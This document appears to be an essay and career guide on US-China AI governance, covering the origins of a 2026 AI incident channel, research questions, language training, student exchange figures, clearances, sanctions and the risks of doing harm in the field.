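The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 looks like a success for researchers, because several had asked for something like it:

- On 3 June 2024, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed a line for both civilian and military AI. His models were the US-Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.
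- On 8 May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, called for a new government dialogue on AI risk.
- On 12 and 14 May, Xiao and Cai each published essays that recommended ways to communicate about AI incidents.
- After the Beijing summit, Elmgren and Koh of IAPS outlined a channel for incident warnings.
- On 3 September, Xiao proposed starting with emergency contact points in particular agencies.
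- By early September, Godek and Elmgren had published the fuller IAPS plan.
- Later that month, American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*.
- On 26 September, the two governments said they had agreed to establish a channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

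Based on these dates alone, at least five groups of authors could claim credit for the agreement. They can't all have caused it, and perhaps none did. So many people were proposing ways to talk about AI risk that almost any agreement on the subject would have come after a published proposal.

The authors and the officials were also reacting to the same events. Two contributors to DigiChina's forum on the May summit, Lizzi Lee and Paul Triolo, pointed to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. According to Lee, China first treated Mythos as hype, then began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed. That would give Beijing a reason to want a channel even if nobody there had read about one. MacCarthy and Schonander also cited Mythos. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave both governments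 another reason to want a channel.

The idea was not new. A US national commission on AI had suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, so American officials could have found the idea in their own government's records. A CNAS study then developed the suggestion. Ruhl disclosed that the fund he manages had paid for that study, so his article and the study are not independent signs of support.

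Officials also influenced researchers. Elmgren and Koh were responding to Bessent's promise of talks on a "protocol", and Godek and Elmgren wrote for a meeting that officials had already planned. Analysts who want to be useful propose what governments seem ready to accept, so the share of their proposals that governments adopt overstates their influence.

The public text has almost none of the details that might have settled the question. The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has one sentence on the channel. It doesn't mention the State Department, which Elmgren and Koh had suggested as host. Bessent's Treasury handled much of the preparation.

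A future text could provide better evidence. Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. If the governments adopted that exclusion in similar words, IAPS would have a fair claim to have shaped the rules. Researchers could then ask the drafters which papers they had used, preferably before showing them any, and compare drafts from before and after each proposal appeared. They should also ask what the drafters would have written without those papers, because a paper that only clarified an existing plan still helped, but less than one that supplied the plan.

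### How the routes compare

| Route | Freedom to choose questions | Access to decisions | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western think tank | Fairly wide, within what funders will support | Briefings and hearings | Most of its work |
| Group focused on long-term risk | Widest | Weak unless staff know officials or become officials | Nearly everything except hazardous details |
| Translator | Wide | Indirect, through other analysts | Nearly everything |
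| Dialogue organiser | Limited to what both sides will discuss | Through participants | Often only a joint statement |
| Technical researcher in China | Wider in universities than in companies | The researcher's own laboratory, sometimes regulators | Papers, but no company secrets |
| Chinese think tank | Limited by ministries' needs | Often direct | Essays, but few internal reports |
| Company adviser | Narrow | Direct access to managers | Little |
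| Government analyst | Narrow | Closest | Little, apart from some test results |

People with better access can usually publish less, so outsiders know least about the jobs that may matter most. Critics can correct a mistake in a think tank's public report on open-weight models, but a mistake in a secret briefing may go uncorrected until the policy fails. Public and secret work therefore depend on each other, and it helps when people have done both.

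### Three research questions for a newcomer

**When do the United States and China answer each other's calls?** Researchers already know of several failures, including the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001. Some calls have succeeded, as in 2020, when American officials reportedly used the defence line to reassure Chinese officers who feared a surprise attack. A newcomer could list every known crisis since April 1998, when, according to War on the Rocks, the two governments announced their leaders' hotline. For each crisis, they would record who asked to talk, through which line, how long the answer took and which side was to blame.

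The data would come from memoirs, press reports, declassified papers and interviews. There are too few cases for reliable statistics, so the best method is to compare similar crises closely. If Chinese officials mostly refuse calls when they think the United States is at fault, a civilian AI line could fail the same way after an accident with American AI agents. A civilian line could be a real improvement if the main obstacle is slow military procedures. Calls that worked may still be secret, which would make the existing lines look less effective than they are.

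**Would both governments report the same AI incidents?** The AI Incident Database contains thousands of entries. A newcomer who reads Chinese could draw 200 at random and ask American and Chinese specialists to decide separately which ones deserve a warning to the other government. Simple agreement would be misleading, because most incidents are minor and both groups would leave them out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

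κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the groups agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each group picks 20 of the 200 incidents, and 10 are the same. They agree on 180 cases, or 90%, which sounds excellent. But chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so κ is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Half of the incidents that one side wanted to hear about would never reach it. The 20 disputed cases would be the most useful result, because negotiators could discuss them one by one.

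**How often does safety research make AI more capable?** The ratings in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* rest on expert judgement and past cases. They are worth checking because research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Such designs help developers who are short of chips, including Chinese developers.

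A newcomer with technical training could take 50 safety papers from each area, sample the later papers that cite them, and record which of those used the safety result to make a model stronger or cheaper. Two people should read each paper independently, since authors often cite work they didn't use. Companies don't publish all their methods, so the count would be a minimum. It would still show whether model evaluations spread more capability than verification methods do, which officials need to know before they agree to share either.

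## Entering the field: training, legal limits and the risk of doing harm

A newcomer with good Chinese and a lot of patience could study unanswered crisis calls, but tracing how AI safety papers spread AI capabilities requires the ability to follow machine-learning research. Few people can do both. Citizenship also affects where people can use these skills, so equally able people may need different plans.

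### Skills for each route

80,000 Hours thinks most people will struggle in jobs based in China without strong Mandarin and familiarity with the culture. It doesn't specify the level of Mandarin each job requires, so the Mandarin column below gives estimates based on what the work involves.

| Route | Mandarin | Technical AI knowledge | Other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western think tank | Reads policy documents | Enough to question a benchmark or chip estimate | International relations, China studies or security studies |
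| Long-term risk group | Needed for Chinese sources | Varies with the question | Can run a project alone |
| Translator | Formal written Chinese | Knows the terms in both languages | Technology translation |
| Dialogue organiser | Fluent speech | Basic | Contacts in both countries |
| Safety researcher in China | Everyday working speech | Publishes at leading AI conferences | Patience to reach a senior post |
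| Chinese think tank | Native or close to it | Computing degree preferred | Postgraduate degree in public policy |
| Company adviser | Fluent in China, useful elsewhere | Can question engineers | Law, for compliance jobs |
| Government analyst | Reads policy documents | Varies by agency | Security studies, often a clearance |

80,000 Hours estimates that full-time students can hold a conversation in Mandarin after six to 18 months. Formal written Chinese takes several years. A practical test for an analyst is to explain which duties in a new draft from the Cyberspace Administration are new and which are binding. Basic Mandarin is less useful to an analyst than it used to be, because AI translation is good enough for a first reading. But AI translation won't reliably show that a phrase could mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and it is a poor substitute for a private conversation.

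Security studies matters most for work on war and crisis channels, where a proposal can fail because its author doesn't know how armed forces handle a warning. French or German helps with work on the EU. It is harder to teach researchers to understand how the other country's officials see a problem when their own colleagues have no sympathy for those officials.

### Degrees, scholarships and fellowships

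In 2018, a university language course in China cost about $300 to $500 a month, and living in Beijing or Shanghai cost about another $1,200 a month. A year came to about $18,000 to $20,400, and would cost more now. Living costs in smaller cities were roughly half as much.

The Schwarzman programme at Tsinghua and the Yenching programme at Peking University are the two best-known scholarships. Both are extremely competitive and bring Chinese and foreign students together to study China and its foreign relations, with more humanities on offer at Yenching. Each teaches mainly in English, so a graduate may have good contacts but still be unable to read Chinese regulations. Yenching is run by a Chinese state university, and an American who wants a government job should ask how a background investigator would view its funding.

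GovAI and IAPS run AI policy fellowships of about three months, in which newcomers write research under supervision. The Horizon fellowship places people in American government offices and think tanks for longer. Anyone applying at the end of 2026 should look for the 2027 rounds and check the citizenship rules.

Most public evidence on the fellowship programmes' results is about where former fellows work. It is a poor measure of what the programmes add, because they pick people who would probably have found good jobs anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place.

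### How far student exchange has fallen

The number of Americans studying in China has fallen proportionally much more than the number of Chinese students in the United States. *US sees fall in Chinese students amid visa delays, security concerns* (Singh, 2025) gives the figures for Americans in China and the peak number of Chinese students in the United States. The latest count of Chinese students there is in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Institute of International Education, 2026), and the figures for Chinese students worldwide are in *Chinese Overseas Student Numbers Drop to a Decade Low* (Caixin, 2026).

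| Group | Peak | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans studying in China for credit | over 11,600 (2018–19) | 1,749 (2023–24) | −85% |
| Chinese students in the United States | over 372,000 (2019–20) | 254,458 (2025–26) | −32% |
| Chinese who left to study abroad that year | 703,500 (2019) | 570,600 (2025) | −19% |

The first two rows measure different things. The American row covers study abroad for credit, which is often a semester, while the Chinese row includes people taking whole degrees and 61,545 graduates in post-study work (Hindustan Times' *India remains top source of international students in US, but numbers drop*). The American number has recovered from a low of 211 in 2021–22, which Han, in *Number of Americans studying in mainland China falls sharply*, reported. It may have stalled since. US embassy staff who contacted Chinese universities around January 2025 found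 1,104 American students, according to Camp, in *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?*

Students in China from other Western countries are harder to count. China reported 380,000 foreign students in 2024–25, of whom 61% came from Asia and 16% from Africa (Samson, 2026, *China’s STEM push draws Asian, African students as US tightens access*). That leaves at most about 87,000 from everywhere else, including Russia and Latin America. UNESCO's total for 2024 is only 194,327 (WENR's *Student Mobility*), so the Western figure could be far lower.

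The number of graduate students from China is the best guide to how many Chinese researchers will work abroad in the future. The United States had 114,043 of these students in 2025–26, 5% fewer than a year earlier. The number may soon fall more sharply, since the US government issued 28% fewer student visas to Chinese applicants in 2025 than in 2024 (Alexander 2026, *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025*).

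USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), a report by an American group that promotes educational exchange, predicts a critical shortage of grounded China expertise within a decade as current experts retire. The number of new experts has probably fallen by less than 85%, because casual students are easier to deter than committed ones. Students can also learn the language in Taiwan, but those who have never lived on the mainland will find it harder to judge which official campaigns people take seriously, and fewer Americans will have Chinese classmates to ask about a puzzling document.

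In September 2026 Xi invited 100,000 young Americans to visit over five years, double his 2023 target, which Chinese state media say China met early (The Straits Times' *Should young Americans study in China?*). That would average 20,000 a year, well above the old peak for Americans studying in China. But most of the visits China arranged after 2023 lasted one to three weeks, and USCET doesn't expect such trips to produce specialists soon.

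### Clearances and other limits on Westerners

Only US citizens can get a security clearance, and close ties to China can disqualify even a citizen. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, makes clearance harder to get. However, USCET's director, Rosie Levine, says there is no clear evidence that studying in China lowers the approval rate (陳, in *安全審查嚇退學子！美媒示警*). Both may be right if a year of study mainly adds delay, while a Chinese spouse or employer raises real doubts. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for years before he became deputy national security adviser, but his case was favourable because he worked for Western news organisations.

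Applicants can help themselves by keeping a record of trips, addresses and foreign contacts, and by checking with the agency before they travel. They can also look at jobs that don't need a clearance. 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at the think tanks it lists don't need one.

The US government has withdrawn much of its support for study in China. The Boren, Fulbright and Critical Language programmes no longer send people to mainland China. 80,000 Hours still cites Boren's preference for applicants who will study in China as a sign that the government values such experience, but this information is out of date. Some American states also restrict their public universities' dealings with China, and a few universities have stopped ordering Chinese books and data.

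In January 2026, China promised to drop its visa requirement for British visitors (ABC Color's *China levanta las sanciones sobre seis diputados británicos que criticaron abusos* (2026)). That helps with attending conferences, but studying or working there still requires a separate visa. China's K visa, launched in October 2025, gives foreign scientists and engineers more flexibility to work there.

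The choice of employer also carries risks. Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are under US trade restrictions. Working at one of them could make it harder to get a security clearance or join a project with Americans later, and an American who passed on controlled technology without a licence would be breaking the law. The Pentagon has a separate list of problematic foreign institutions, which names 130, 88 of them in China (任, 2026, *China fordert Ende der US-Sanktionen gegen chinesische Forschungseinrichtungen*). Since July 2026 the list has included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which both have AI safety researchers.

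### Limits on Chinese citizens

Chinese citizens who want to study or work on AI in the United States face closer checks than most. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party links or in sensitive fields, though Trump later said he would allow 600,000 Chinese students. American officials now screen applicants' social media. In September 2026 a judge blocked a four-year limit on student stays (UA.News, *Number of new international students in the US falls by 18%*). The next month the government proposed charging colleges up to $100,000 for each foreign student they recommend for post-study work (Higher Ed Dive, *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*). Few colleges could afford the fee if it took effect.

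Since 2020, Chinese students have needed security vetting for postgraduate study in AI in Britain. Studying abroad for more than six months can also disqualify a person from some public-sector jobs in China, such as certain police posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. People who become important in a Chinese laboratory may therefore lose the foreign contacts that made them useful to this field.

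### Chinese law and sanctions

Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit needs an official sponsor and police registration to open an office in China, or a Chinese partner to run a temporary project. It may not raise money there. Data rules can require approval before "important data" leaves the country, and partners in a joint test may not know in advance whether their results fall into that category. The 2023 version of the counter-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security, a phrase broad enough to worry researchers who collect unpublished material.

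USCET reports that China has denied some scholars visas because of their work and stopped a few people from leaving the country, but that incidents affecting American students and scholars remain extremely rare. Rosie Levine and the political scientist Rush Doshi want leaders to guarantee that exchange students won't face undue risk from China's security services. Xi did not publicly give that assurance when he made his invitation (The Business Times' *美国年轻人应该去中国留学吗？*).

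China's 2021 sanctions on MERICS probably still stand. China imposed them as part of a round of sanctions on ten Europeans and four institutions (MERICS, 2021). It dropped its measures against members of the European Parliament in 2025 but kept those on MERICS, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). An unofficial database also still lists the institute (OpenSanctions' *Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS)*). In January 2026 China lifted sanctions on sitting British parliamentarians, who said other campaigners still appeared to be sanctioned (The Independent's *MPs hit by China sanctions*).

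Few AI researchers need to expect the same treatment. China added 39 targets under its main sanctions law in 2025, down from 113 in 2024, and has mostly used the law against defence companies and some human-rights advocates (Mondaq's *China Tightens Sanctions And Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*). Writing about surveillance in Xinjiang is riskier than writing about model evaluations. That could tempt researchers to avoid writing about Xinjiang, and their readers would not know what they had left out.

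### Ways to do harm, and precautions

People in this field can make matters worse even when they are careful and well-meaning.

A safety researcher may speed up AI development. Training that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a safety team can make a reckless company look responsible. A researcher should find out before taking a job whether the company's leaders have ever delayed a release for safety reasons. They should also consider, before publishing, what a developer short of chips could do with the result.

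Sensitive information can leak through conversation as well as through a stolen laptop, for example when a tester explains why a model failed a question about pathogens. Partners should agree in writing what they may share, have someone with security training check it, and travel with devices that hold only that material. Newcomers should also know how spies can begin to recruit someone. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, accepted $120 for an essay on US-China relations. Chinese intelligence officers later paid him $70,000 to apply for American government jobs, and in 2011 a US court sentenced him to four years in prison. An unusually generous offer for a simple report is a reason to call the university or embassy.

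Foreigners can endanger Chinese colleagues by quoting them. A remark that sounds mild to a foreigner may seem disloyal in China, and any trouble usually starts after the visitor has gone home. Chinese colleagues should decide what they put in writing, see any quotation before it is published, and be free to refuse without giving a reason. Notes should include names only when necessary.

Safety work can also feed surveillance or military uses. The methods that train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas can also train it to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square, and more reliable image recognition makes camera surveillance more effective in any country. Before starting a project, researchers should write down who is likely to use the work and what would make them stop the project. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether the same thing would happen without them. That is a fair question,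 but researchers could use it to excuse almost anything.

Careless claims can deepen hostility between China and the West. An analyst who reports, based on one ambiguous phrase, that China's leaders have ordered a race to AGI gives American officials a reason to speed up. Translations can also misrepresent Western ideas in China. An early Chinese translation of "effective altruism" sounded like a foreign political ideology and implied great self-sacrifice, making it a poor way to introduce the idea to a government wary of outside movements. Analysts can guard against such errors by quoting the original words, stating how much authority the document has, and asking a reader from the other country to check the draft.

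The last danger is acting alone. Suppose 20 researchers each know of a flaw that would be disastrous to publish, and each has a 3% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If each also needed a colleague's agreement, and colleagues independently made the same mistake 3% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%. Real colleagues share friends and assumptions, so the gain would be smaller, and the second opinion should come from outside the group. Requiring agreement can also silence the one person who is right. Someone who has found real wrongdoing should take advice about it, but shouldn't need everybody's permission to report it.

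### Expected impact of one career

80,000 Hours bases its "sometimes recommended" rating on what it calls a shallow investigation, whereas the broader 2018 guide had a medium-depth one behind it. The newer review expects the median person to have little impact and a few to have a very large one, because outsized impact depends on four conditions:

1. The person is in a position to influence key decisions when those decisions come up.
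2. They have the judgement and expertise to push in the right direction.
3. AI turns out to have major dangers or benefits.
4. The coordination problem is solvable but wouldn't solve itself.

The conclusion about the median follows almost automatically from requiring all four conditions. If the conditions were independent, each would need a probability above 84% for all four to hold more often than not (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). Few ambitious careers would meet that standard, so a low median doesn't count especially against this one. It is still a reason for people who would be unhappy without visible results to choose other work.

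The review doesn't discuss the fact that the conditions aren't independent across people. The last two depend on the world, so they hold either for everyone in the field or for no one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they hold, and that each person then has a 10% chance of meeting the first two. Any one person has a 4% chance of mattering a great deal. If those chances were independent, a field of 100 people would almost certainly contain someone who did. Because everyone shares the last two conditions, there is a 60% chance that nobody does, and recruiting another hundred people wouldn't change that. A donor who supports the whole field should therefore also fund work that helps if China and the West never agree, such as domestic regulation.

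The list omits two considerations. One is whether somebody else would have done the job as well, which is less likely if the person has a rare combination of skills, such as fluent Chinese and a machine-learning doctorate. The other is the risk of doing harm. If a person has a 4% chance of producing a large benefit and a 2% chance of causing equally large damage, cutting the chance of damage to 1% does as much good as raising the chance of benefit to 5%, and is probably easier.

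The test may also be too strict. A translator who corrects a misleading phrase, or an analyst who stops a bad claim from reaching a minister, does some good without meeting all four conditions. People who leave the field can still use their knowledge of China in business, journalism or ordinary diplomacy, so a failed attempt wastes less than it would in a narrower field.

### Two people, two plans

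A 23-year-old American with a politics degree and two years of college Mandarin might hope to work on export controls at the Commerce Department. She can get a clearance, which most people in the field cannot, but she can't yet read a Chinese regulation. A year of intensive study in Taipei would fix much of that with little risk to her clearance. A year at Tsinghua would teach her more about the mainland but might lengthen her clearance investigation. If she is set on government, the safer route is to study in Taipei and then do a policy fellowship, with a short organised trip to the mainland. If a think tank would suit her just as well, Beijing is the better choice, because good Western analysts with recent experience there are becoming scarce.

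A 28-year-old Chinese citizen who is finishing a doctorate at an American university on how language models work internally needs no language training. He will never hold a US security clearance while he keeps his citizenship. He lacks a policy background, which he could start to build with a three-month fellowship if he can get the visa. At Peking University he could do safety research and, once senior, advise on Chinese standards. Z.ai might offer him better equipment, but the trade restrictions on the company could end his joint work with Americans. If he is unsure, he should probably take a first job in the West, because moving home later would be easier than getting back into the United States. If he already knows he wants to influence Chinese developers, waiting would lose him time, and he should go once he has found a laboratory whose head already works on safety.
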